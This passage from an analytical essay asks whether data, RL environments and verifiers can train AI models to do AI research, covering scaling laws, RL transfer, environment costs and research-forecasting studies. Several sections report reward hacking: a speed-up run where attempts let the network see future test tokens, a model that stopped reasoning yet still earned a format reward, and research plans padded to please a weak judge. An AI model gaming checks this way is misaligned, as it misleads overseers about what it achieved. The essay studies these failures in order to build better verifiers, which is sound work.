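Patel answers that pretrained models still need a lot of data for each additional skill. Suppliers recruit specialists just to turn old files into polished Word documents. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up grading rubrics, while someone who already has an education doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. In RL, a model may also attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

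These purchases suggest that learning from the input falls short of what customers want. They don't show how little data would work, because companies are paying for reliability across millions of users. Unless developers solve continual learning, a model also loses what it learned from the input when the session ends. In AI research, a model can read a paper and try its method, which is a large part of the job, but judgement built up over years of experiments is harder to put into the input.

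Steven Byrnes has proposed a comparison in which a neural network gets the same experience as a human learning to drive. The network would spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then get 30 hours of driving lessons. He thinks no existing general-purpose algorithm would learn to drive this way. If one could, he argues, companies would have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. A possible reply is that a car's computer can't hold a large enough network. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each, while the human brain has more than 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells.

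### How much larger models could help

Larger models do need less data to reach a given loss. Patel treats each synapse as one weight and guesses that leading models have about five trillion weights, so a 20-fold increase would bring them to the size of the brain. The scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper gives an idea of how much data that would save:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

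The second term is the extra loss that comes from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss that comes from having finite data. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade the number of weights, N, against the number of training tokens, D. The loss is lowest when

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At that point, the size term is β/α times the data term, so together they equal (1 + β/α) times the data term. Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. Its size term falls to zero, and the developer can cut the data to a smaller amount D′ before the loss returns to where it was:

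$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With the Chinchilla paper's exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the answer is about 8.5. Patel rounds it to ten. If β is 0.37, the value Whitfill used from controlled experiments, it falls to 7.3. Models of finite size save less:

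| Size compared with the compute-optimal model | Reduction in data at the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7-fold |
| 20 times | 4.5-fold |
| 100 times | 6-fold |
| Infinite | 8.5-fold |

Under this law, a model the size of the brain would need 4.5 times less data than a compute-optimal model with five trillion weights, which accounts for little of the 50,000-fold gap. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

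Commercial models could save more data than the table suggests, because developers rarely choose the compute-optimal size. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that they favor smaller models trained on more tokens, which cost less to run. A model with a tenth of the optimal number of weights and ten times the optimal amount of data takes the same compute to train. By the same formula, an infinitely large model could match it with about 200 times less data. Part of the gap between models and people therefore comes from developers' decision to save money on running the model. But even a 200-fold saving would only reduce a 50,000-fold gap to 250-fold.

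All these figures depend on the law holding for models and datasets far outside the range where researchers fitted it. The law also predicts only the loss. People are worse at guessing the next token than even the language models of 2022, yet someone who has read 200 million words can learn things from a few examples that a leading model can't. The derivation is a good argument that adding weights to today's training recipe won't close the gap, but it doesn't limit what a different recipe could do.

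### Getting more from the same text

Researchers have started to look for such recipes. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. They asked how good a model one could train on a fixed set of text with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens, about as much language as Patel's 18-year-old has taken in.

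The obvious approach is to train on the same text repeatedly. Earlier experiments found that up to four passes work almost as well as the same amount of new text, but the benefit of further passes fades quickly. Kim and colleagues found that with enough passes the model gets worse because it overfits, meaning that it learns the details of its training text at the expense of its performance on new text. Larger models also overfit, and with the usual settings a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

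Simply increasing weight decay fixed this. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which discourages overfitting. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With it, the loss fell steadily as models grew, and the exponent on model size was 1.02 instead of Chinchilla's 0.34. This is direct evidence that the law's constants depend on the training recipe.

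The researchers gained more by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each beat the best loss they predicted for a single model of unlimited size. They measured each gain by how much more data the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss:

| Recipe | Best models they trained | Extrapolated to unlimited compute |
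|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09-fold | 2.29-fold |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.75-fold | 5.17-fold |

An ensemble takes more compute to run than a single model, but distilling it into one model keeps much of its advantage. The team trained one 300-million-weight model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight models of that size, and the single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

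Kim and colleagues got their largest gain by taking Llama 3.2 3B, which had already finished pretraining, and training it further on four billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight such models together averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They therefore report a 17.5-fold reduction in data. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of their method, because the model with more data kept its original settings, and smaller batches alone had raised the score on four billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Still, this setup is the closest to that of an AI laboratory, which would start with a capable model and try to teach it from a limited stock of research records.

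In a second study, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each web page up to 32 times, then trained models on the rewrites and the originals together. This improved data efficiency 1.48-fold. Joining all the rewrites of a page into one long document raised the gain to 1.64-fold. Splitting the page into pieces and inserting an explanation of how each piece follows from the text before it raised the gain to 1.80-fold. These gains came on top of those from ensembling. However, Llama 3.1 8B had been trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the benefit may come from knowledge in that data. The researchers argue from further tests that this doesn't explain all of it.

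*NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public project by qlabs.sh, trained an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total on 100 million tokens, and it matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. Later work in the same setting raised this tenfold gain in data efficiency to almost 13-fold.

It is uncertain whether such savings would last at the scale of a commercial model. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, and they predict from fitted curves that the advantage stays about the same as data grows. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, got a less hopeful result with models of 14 million to 600 million weights. They repeated or paraphrased a fixed set of text, and found that the extra compute spent training on it replaces less new data as either the model or the original dataset grows. They didn't include ensembles in those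 fits, so both results can be right.

A 13-fold saving in data could still be useful, though it is tiny beside a 50,000-fold gap, because a laboratory doesn't need to match people's sample efficiency across everything they learn. If it needed ten million worked research problems and could afford only one million, a tenfold saving would be enough.

All of these methods save data by using more compute, and some game-playing systems do this to a greater degree. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, learns a model of how a game responds and uses it to plan, so each real attempt yields many simulated ones. With the equivalent of two hours' play per game, its typical score across 26 Atari games was above the human benchmark. But it did badly at games that require long exploration, scoring 100 in one where people score about 70,000. A network that predicts the results of AI experiments would have the same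 trouble wherever there were few real results to learn from.

### Does RL add abilities?

Efficient learning matters less if skills carry over from one task to another. Most of the evidence on this transfer concerns RL, and the first question is whether RL teaches a model anything new.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. A measure called pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. With one attempt, it measures reliability. With hundreds, it shows which problems the model can solve at all. An invented example with two problems shows how the two can move in opposite directions:

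| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average score with one attempt | 3.5% | 45% |
| Average score with 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

The researchers found this pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion weights. After RL, the models solved more problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given one attempt at each, but the versions without RL overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight model without RL solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than the same model with RL. In a separate run, RL raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26% to 42.5%, but the score with 256 attempts fell.

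A model given hundreds of attempts might get some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. In one set of 25 such problems, the model without RL gave at least one sound argument for the correct answer on 24. The trend was the same in programming, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test. On one competition exam, the model without RL could also solve almost every problem that the RL model solved.

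Six RL algorithms performed about equally well. Distillation differed from RL in that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its original version at every number of attempts.

If this held for all RL, models would have to learn each research ability from pretraining or demonstrations, and RL would only make that ability reliable. That would support the view that the lack of superhuman data is the obstacle, because nobody could demonstrate superhuman research.

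But making a model more reliable can give it new abilities on long tasks. If a job takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will finish about one job in a million. If RL raises its success on each step to 99%, it will finish about 82% of them. The first model could already do every step, but no practical number of attempts would have shown that it could do the whole job. Most problems in the study were short enough to solve in one answer, and Yue and colleagues suggest that RL with many rounds of interaction might give different results.

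Their models are also small and old. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem in an 88-hour run, and it is hard to believe that a model without RL would have found the solution in a few hundred attempts. But nobody has published a repeat of the test on a leading model of 2026.

### Longer and broader training

Perhaps the RL in the study stopped too early or explored too little. ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model improved steadily, then reached a plateau after about 3,000 steps. It started improving again when its training continued with 512 rollouts per task instead of 16, whereas more steps with 16 rollouts eventually made it worse.

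They attribute the difference to what happens to answers the model didn't try. Probabilities must add up to one, so when training raises the probability of some answers, it lowers that of others. If the model makes only a few attempts, it will miss many correct answers, and training may make those less likely. In a simulation with 10,000 correct answers among 128,000 options, some correct answers lost probability when samples were small, but none did when samples were very large.

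This could explain why the models trained by Yue and colleagues could no longer solve some problems they once could. They were trained with only eight attempts per problem, and raising the number to 32 helped slightly. The renewed progress in *BroRL* shows that a plateau can come from the method rather than from a limit on what RL can teach. But higher average scores alone don't show that the model gained new abilities, because solving the same problems more reliably also raises them.

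So many rollouts are affordable only where each attempt is cheap, which rules out tasks that need a full training run.

### Problems at the edge of what a model can do

Experiments on commercial models can't easily settle this dispute, because nobody outside the companies that make them knows what was in the pretraining data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) controlled the data by training small models of 100 million weights entirely on artificial word problems. Each problem is a chain of arithmetic operations presented as a story, for example about animals in a zoo. The researchers marked an answer correct only if every step was right.

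In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. RL on these problems made the models more reliable but didn't increase the number they could solve in 128 attempts, just as Yue and colleagues had found. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve occasionally, gave them new abilities. They also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which they had almost never solved and which weren't in the RL training. The largest gain in the study was 42% at 128 attempts.

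Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adds abilities when its tasks are just beyond what the model can do reliably. They suggest choosing tasks that a model fails on a single attempt but solves when given many, and harder ones as it improves. To train a model to do research this way, a laboratory would need someone to build enough intermediate tasks for the model to succeed sometimes at every stage.

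The team also tested whether skills carry over to a new setting. In pretraining, the models saw problems of up to 20 operations in one kind of story, but only the simplest, two-operation problems in another. RL then trained them equally on both kinds of story. If the second kind had made up 0.1% or less of pretraining, the models didn't learn to solve its harder problems, despite practicing on them. If it had made up 1%, they learned to solve even the hardest.

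In that experiment, 1% of pretraining was about 100 million tokens. Nobody knows whether a large model needs a similar share, a similar number of tokens or much less of either. If there is a minimum, programming data surely exceeds it, but data on why researchers drop one experiment and choose another might not, because they write down so little of that reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also found that mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, with the same compute. A laboratory could therefore use even a modest collection of research records to prepare a model for RL.

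### Transfer between domains

The two settings in those experiments use the same arithmetic. Skills have to carry over much further for a model trained on only some kinds of research to do the others well. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) studies the gap between mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and open-ended conversation, where another model has to judge it. The researchers varied the RL questions separately from the scoring method. Training on ordinary chat questions, scored by a model, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

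This looks like very broad transfer, but it also fits the view that RL mainly brings out existing abilities, since a model that improves at mathematics without practising it probably had the ability already. The models had only three to eight billion weights and answered in one turn without long reasoning, and each training run took about a day on one processor. Transfer also wasn't equal in both directions, so success in one direction doesn't guarantee it in the other. For AI research, the direction that matters most is from tasks software can score, such as speeding up a small network, to judgements it can't score.

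Longer tasks are closer to research, but there is less evidence about them. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that most open work on RL trains models in one field, usually programming or mathematics, and reports improvement in that field. The paper proposes comparing environments by what they require of a model rather than by subject. This makes sense for research, because debugging a training run may have more in common with diagnosing a broken server than with writing a paper about neural networks.

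In Forethought's September 2026 essay, Davidson writes that generalization from RL "still seems to be fairly limited". Von Werra is similarly doubtful, while Amodei expects RL to generalize more as companies add more kinds of tasks. The published experiments can't show who is right, because they use small models and few kinds of tasks, while Amodei's claim is about large models trained on many kinds.

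An experiment could settle whether models need training data for every research skill. Researchers would train a leading model on a wide range of research tasks but leave out one kind, such as choosing which of several large experiments to run. They would then compare it on that kind of task with a second model that had practiced it, giving each model one attempt and then many. If the first model did almost as well as the second, and improved further as the range of other tasks grew, laboratories wouldn't need data for every skill. This would favor Amodei's view and make it plausible that training on ordinary tasks could lead to superhuman research. If the first model did no better than before RL, laboratories would need data for every skill, and the case for a new learning algorithm would be stronger.

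The number of task sets a laboratory needs could depend heavily on how far models generalise. Suppose AI research involves 200 skills. If training on one skill also taught nine related ones, the laboratory might need only 20 sets of tasks. If nothing carried over, it would need 200, including sets for skills that it has hardly any examples of and no good way to score.

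## Producing the data and environments that would train an AI researcher

Some parts of a researcher's job already have both training examples and a way to score attempts, while others have neither:

| Part of the job | Data that exists | What could score an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Public software projects, with their history and tests | Automated tests |
| Running experiments | Scripts, settings and logs, mostly inside AI companies | Whether the run finishes within its budget and measures what it should |
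| Diagnosing failures | Bug reports and forum answers, but few records of large failed runs | Whether the repaired run works |
| Judging results | Papers, peer reviews and some failed replications | A repeat of the experiment |
| Choosing questions | Published papers, which mostly omit rejected ideas | Later experiments, citations or expert opinion |

Even in coding, tests don't fully measure the quality of a solution. A researcher at a young AI laboratory told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests, although some involve better engineering decisions.

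Laboratories can make their own data for training a model to diagnose failed runs. An engineer adds a fault to a working training script, such as a learning rate ten times too high, and saves the logs of the failed run. The model has to find the cause, and a program compares its answer with the known fault. To practice judging results, the model could read a report from which someone has removed an essential control experiment. But engineers can only add mistakes they have thought of, and the failures that delay a laboratory by weeks are often new.

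Choosing questions is the hardest skill to practice, because it may take months of experiments to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

### One environment from start to finish

Making a training script faster without making the trained model worse is ordinary work in AI research, and it has a clear score. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns the code of the NanoGPT speedrun into an environment for this work. The starting script takes 35.9 minutes to train the speedrun's small network to a loss of 3.28 on text not used in training.

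The task is a prompt that contains the script and asks for an idea to improve it. The workspace consists of the script, fixed sets of training and test text, and eight processors. Runs to a target loss would vary greatly in length, so the researchers gave every attempt 25 minutes and measured the final loss. A change that speeds up learning produces a lower loss.

In each rollout, the model reasons about the script and describes a change in words, such as averaging the network's weights from different points in the run. A code-writing model then drafts ten versions of the change. It can revise a version that doesn't fit the existing code up to twice, and it submits the first version that fits. Scheduling software finds eight free processors and runs the modified script on them.

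The verifier is a program that measures the loss on the test text. The score is one divided by the loss, or zero if the run crashed. Si and colleagues locked the measurement settings so that no attempt could raise its score by changing them. Several times during early development, an attempt changed the attention layers so that the network could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. This lowers the measured loss without making the network any better, so the final verifier reveals the test text one token at a time.

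Each round of RL runs 128 attempts in parallel on 1,024 processors. The training software compares their scores and adjusts the weights of the model that proposes ideas, but not those of the model that writes the code. The next round uses the updated model.

### Scoring an attempt against its group

A score means little without a comparison, because a loss of 3.2 might be excellent for one script and poor for another. Many laboratories use a method called group relative policy optimization, which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

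$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the score of attempt *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the scores in its group. Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the verifier gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and one of the 16 attempts in a group succeeds. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The successful attempt gets a value of about 3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26, so a rare success has a strong effect. But if all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the group.

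That happens most of the time if the model succeeds in only 1% of its attempts:

$$0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$$

About 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. On average, the laboratory has to run 6.7 groups, or 108 attempts, to get one the model can learn from. If demonstrations first raise the success rate to 10%, about 81% of groups contain a success. Easier tasks help in the same way, but if they are so easy that all 16 attempts succeed, the model learns no more than it does when all 16 fail.

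One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time. The model may begin to solve some of the 0% tasks as it improves, and the laboratory might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A task the model never solves may be impossible, so before using it, the laboratory should have someone solve it without seeing the answer.

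Partial credit avoids much of this waste. In the speed-up environment, two working scripts almost never reach exactly the same loss, so nearly every group has differences the model can learn from.

### What the model learned

Si and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B in this environment for 68 rounds. Its average score rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but its best score per round showed no clear improvement. At the start, 51 of the 128 attempts proposed one of two simple changes: replacing one kind of normalization layer with another, or averaging weights from different points in the run. By the end, 119 did. The model also came to reason less before answering, probably because longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which crashed more often.

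The scoring rule explains part of this. The original script reaches a loss of 3.255 in the time allowed, which scores 0.307. In a separate experiment, the best idea reached a loss of 3.141, which scores only slightly higher, at 0.318. A crash scores zero, so an idea that good would have to work more than 96% of the time to outscore, on average, a harmless change that always works.

A laboratory could change the rule so that improvements on the original script count for much more. But that might not be enough. In a second environment, the model had to improve a method for teaching a small network mathematics, and the score was the network's accuracy. A good idea could therefore score far higher than a safe one, but the best score did not rise there either.

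The best ideas in both environments came from an evolutionary search, which didn't change any weights. A model proposed a batch of ideas, received the results, and then proposed variations on the ideas that had worked, along with some new ones. Within ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a script that reached the target loss in 19.7 minutes. The best human entry in the speedrun at the time took less than 2.1 minutes.

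This experiment doesn't show that RL always makes a model's ideas less varied. Qwen3-30B was trained on one script with one prompt, so it could settle on two changes that suited that script. Training on thousands of different scripts would make such a narrow strategy less rewarding.

### Why long tasks cost more

Each of the 68 rounds used up to 427 accelerator-hours (hours on one processor such as an H100). Ettinger and colleagues' figures for Olmo 3 imply a price of about $2 per accelerator-hour, so each round cost up to about $850 and the whole experiment up to about $58,000.

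Costs rise steeply as tasks get longer. The table assumes groups of 16 attempts at $2 per accelerator-hour. The second row uses the speed-up environment's 25-minute runs, and the other tasks are invented.

| Task | Accelerator-hours per attempt | Cost of one group | Cost of 10,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | 0.1 | $3.20 | $32,000 |
| Speed up a small training script | 3.3 | $107 | $1.1 million |
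| Run a one-day experiment on 8 accelerators | 192 | $6,100 | $61 million |
| Run a 60-day project on 64 accelerators | 92,160 | $2.9 million | $29 billion |

One group of 60-day projects would cost more than training Olmo 3 did. The model would also fail more often, because it would have to get every stage right. If it succeeded in 1% of attempts, the laboratory would spend almost $20 million for each group that contained a success.

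Each weight update would also have to wait two months for the scores. More processors wouldn't shorten the wait, because the model has to learn from one round of attempts before it can make better ones. Six updates would take a year. It would also be hard to tell from one score at the end of a project which of the thousands of decisions were good.

So laboratories have strong reasons to score parts of projects, test ideas on small models, and predict results instead of running every experiment.

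### Projects that last for months

Another argument is that months-long projects lack training data, regardless of what they cost to score. An AI that took over a project after six months would have to use earlier versions of the code, the results of dozens of experiments, error reports and colleagues' comments, as a human researcher does. Models train mostly on much shorter texts, and the long ones, such as books and programs, are usually finished products. Hardly any public records cover a long project from the first idea to the result, including the dead ends.

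Today's models can't easily write the missing records, since a model that can't run such a project probably can't write a realistic account of one. Davidson expects AI to make its own training data, but he assumes an AI workforce that already matches human researchers.

Companies could record people instead, but this would produce far more short examples than long ones. Suppose a company recorded 1,000 researchers for a year, and each finished a small piece of work every two hours. The company would get about a million short episodes but only 2,000 six-month projects.

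The usual reply is that models can handle long tasks by combining skills learned on short ones. A person on a six-month project reads notes, looks up old results and decides what to do next, without keeping all the work in mind. A model that did each of these things well might manage a long project without having trained on one. The toy experiment in which a model went from problems of length five to length 160 shows that this kind of extension is possible when every step is alike.

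Barber and Denain heard partial support for this reply from people in the industry. One researcher said that training tasks should draw on shared skills, so that what a model learns in one task helps with others. But other people reported growing demand for longer tasks, which suggests that short ones don't teach everything customers want.

Short tasks leave out decisions whose consequences appear much later. For example, a team might choose a small set of test questions in the first week and discover in the fifth month that its comparisons were mostly noise. A model trained on two-hour tasks would never be penalized for that choice.

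A laboratory could teach a model to decide what to do next in a research project without training it on complete projects. It could show the model a real project as it stood in, say, the third week, ask it to choose the next step, and score the answer using what the team later learned. One project might supply dozens of these decisions. The scores would be uncertain, though, because nobody knows what would have happened if the team had chosen differently.

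### Who makes environments, and what they cost

When Barber and Denain published their interviews in January 2026, AI companies were getting environments from specialized start-ups, older data suppliers such as Surge, and their own staff. A company may build environments itself to keep its training priorities secret, to avoid paying a supplier's profit margin, or because it already employs experts in the subject. The last reason applies especially to AI research. Some outside suppliers also cover AI research, and Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, has offered payments for environments that include NanoGPT speedruns.

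Building the workspace is mostly ordinary engineering. Writing good tasks takes knowledge of the subject and experience with what current models can do. The builders then let models attempt the tasks, look for ways the models earn a high score without doing the work, and revise the verifier, often many times.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though an especially complex software task can cost $20,000. A copy of a website for models to practice on costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much.

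Mechanize estimates that an AI company spends about $2,400 on computing power for each task during RL, so a cheap task with a faulty verifier can waste more money than it saves. The $2,400 would pay for about 22 groups of 16 attempts at the speed-up task, but less than half a group of one-day experiments.

In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. Projections put OpenAI's spending on research computing much higher, at around $19 billion for 2026. Transformer later reported that AI companies use most of their research computing power to produce data and run internal experiments, not for final training runs. So what they pay outside suppliers is only part of what they spend on data.

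The people who build environments disagree about whether experts are scarce. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. AI companies worry, for example, that contractors will have a language model write the tasks. Peter McIntyre told Transformer that his company struggles to hire enough experts in attacking AI systems to build environments that teach models to resist such attacks. He warned that rushing the work would "just produce slop."

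Both accounts can be right, because many people can judge a spreadsheet but few can judge an experiment in training a leading model. Those few are also the researchers an AI company least wants to interrupt. Recording them at work would take less of their time, but Transformer reports that models probably can't learn much from such unstructured recordings with current methods.

### When the verifier rewards the wrong thing

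Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the mark of a good environment. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the task's designer intended. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might find the solution online or search the project's saved history for a later version in which a person fixed it.

AI research offers many opportunities for this, because the model often edits the same code that produces its score. In the speed-up environment, the model could train the network on the test text or change how the script measures loss. Keeping the measuring code where the model can't edit it prevents some of this, but it wouldn't have stopped the attempts that revealed future tokens, because they changed only the network.

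An attempt can also get a high score by luck. The final loss varies a little with the network's random starting weights, so the best of 128 attempts may be ahead partly because its starting weights were favorable. Repeating the best runs with new starting weights would reveal this, but it would take more accelerator time.

When a program can't check the work, another model usually has to judge it. The judge may score long, confident answers above correct ones, and a model trained on those scores will learn to write that way. To try to avoid this, some experiments in training models on research judgment have used the recorded results of old experiments, and others have given the judge specific criteria.

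### Learning which ideas will work

Published papers contain the results of thousands of experiments, which a laboratory can use without rerunning them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used such results to train a model to predict which of two ideas would work better. Both ideas in each pair came from the same conference paper, which reduced the risk that differences in experimental setup decided the outcome. The researchers described both ideas without their results and labeled the one that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks as the winner.

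The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs of ideas and also gave it summaries of related older papers. The 1,585 test pairs each included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the same idea when the researchers swapped the order. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from about 51% to 77%.

Wen and colleagues also had human researchers judge 45 of the test pairs, all in language processing. A majority vote among five of them was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the model was right on 29 (64.4%), a difference of only seven pairs. Each researcher spent only about nine minutes on a pair, much less than a team would normally spend before committing to a project.

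The most realistic test used unpublished ideas, about half of them written by AI. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. The model predicted whether each idea would beat an existing method, and it was right in 21 of 33 cases. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) reached the same 77% with a model of only eight billion parameters. They made 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on a benchmark, and kept 869 for testing. GPT-5, with no special training for the task, scored 61%.

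But the training and test ideas often came from the same leaderboards, so the model could learn what tends to win on a particular benchmark. On leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular properties, the best version of the model scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. Random guessing would score about 25%, because an answer that changes with the order of the ideas counts as wrong. So the small model had learned something that carried over to other fields, but it lost most of its lead there.

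Both teams found it hard to make the model explain its choices. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, accuracy fell to 48%. Mule and colleagues tried RL, with a reward for the right answer and a smaller one for putting the reasoning and answer in the right format. Partway through training, the model stopped reasoning but still earned the format reward. When they penalized short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before answering.

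In one version, fine-tuning the model on a small set of written explanations before RL led to coherent reasoning. In another, the model often justified its choice by claiming that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. This failure matters because, to improve an idea, a researcher needs to know why it might work.

Papers also leave out many of the worst ideas. The losing idea in a pair was usually good enough for someone to publish or to use as a comparison, but a researcher has to recognize ideas that would fail completely. AI companies could get better data from their own records, which include experiments they never published.

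### Training models to propose research

Predicting a winner is easier than proposing an idea or planning a study. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans without running the experiments. For each of 6,872 machine-learning papers, a language model extracted the research goal and up to 15 requirements a good plan should meet, and another model cut the list to ten. For a paper on improving the instructions AI models use to operate software tools, one requirement was that the method work for many models.

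Qwen3-30B then wrote plans for these goals, eight at a time, and RL favored the better plans in each group. An unchanged copy of Qwen3-30B judged the plans. It had access to the requirements, which made judging a plan easier than writing one, and it checked each relevant part of the plan for general faults such as vagueness or weak justification. The score was the share of requirements that the plan met without any such fault. Early versions of the model learned to write very long plans, so Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words.

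Twenty-five experts then compared plans that the model wrote for 100 new goals before and after training. Three experts assessed each pair, which took 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10 after training. They found the new plans more thorough but less practical, and chose them as more feasible only 36% of the time.

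The judge's weaknesses explain some of this. After about 120 training steps, its scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The plans had started to include needless details that seemed to raise the weaker judge's scores. The researchers used the version from step 100 for their main results. A laboratory training the best model in the world would have no stronger model to catch this problem, so it would need people to check the plans.

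Skills carried over between fields. Training on medical papers improved plans for machine learning by about 15%, as judged by a panel of leading models. Goel and colleagues suggest that the training may mostly bring out planning abilities the model already had, much as Yue and colleagues concluded about RL on mathematics.

A plan starts from a goal someone else has chosen. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to teach models to choose the idea as well, using citations as a measure of its value. From 2.1 million papers, they made 720,341 pairs in which both papers came from the same field and period but one had many more citations. They then trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. This raised a 30-billion-weight model's accuracy from 70% to 83%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 82%. The trained model was equally accurate on papers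 published in 2025, after the period covered by its training pairs.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to train a model that reads a paper and proposes a follow-up study. The judge compared every idea in a group with every other, and each idea's score was the share of comparisons it won. This nearly always gives the model something to learn from, but if all the ideas in a group are bad, training still favors the one that wins the most comparisons.

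Three leading models rated the trained model's ideas above those of its original version for 81.5% of papers. But when the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the figure was still 73%. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to write ideas that language models rate highly, and a smaller part from the citations.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, also trained a model to generate ideas that would attract citations. To make their evaluation less circular, they estimated the impact of its ideas by comparing them with real ideas that had addressed the same research goal, taking into account how many citations the real ideas had received. By that estimate, the trained model's ideas had more impact than those of the original model or of one that had only been fine-tuned.

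Citations are a doubtful measure of what an AI company needs. Papers on popular topics get many citations, while a trick that makes training 5% cheaper may get few and still save the company millions of dollars. Tong and colleagues found that their judge's advantage remained when the two papers were on similar topics or were linked to the same professor, so the judge wasn't relying only on popular topics or well-known names. However, nobody carried out the proposed studies to see whether they worked.

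People would need more than 20,000 hours to try one idea for each of the 200 papers in Tong and colleagues' main test, assuming each idea took 103 hours, the average for the unpublished ideas in Wen and colleagues' test. An automated system like the one Si and colleagues built could test hundreds of ideas much faster, but only those whose value shows up in a short training run.

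## What current systems achieve in AI research

AI companies already use their models for much of their research, and by November 2026 several groups had measured how well the models do it. Many of the figures come from the companies themselves, and the results differ greatly between kinds of work.

### Engineering and directed research

The most impressive measured results are in engineering. Anthropic gives its models code that trains a neural network and asks them to make it run faster. By the company's own measurements, the speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few percent in early 2025.

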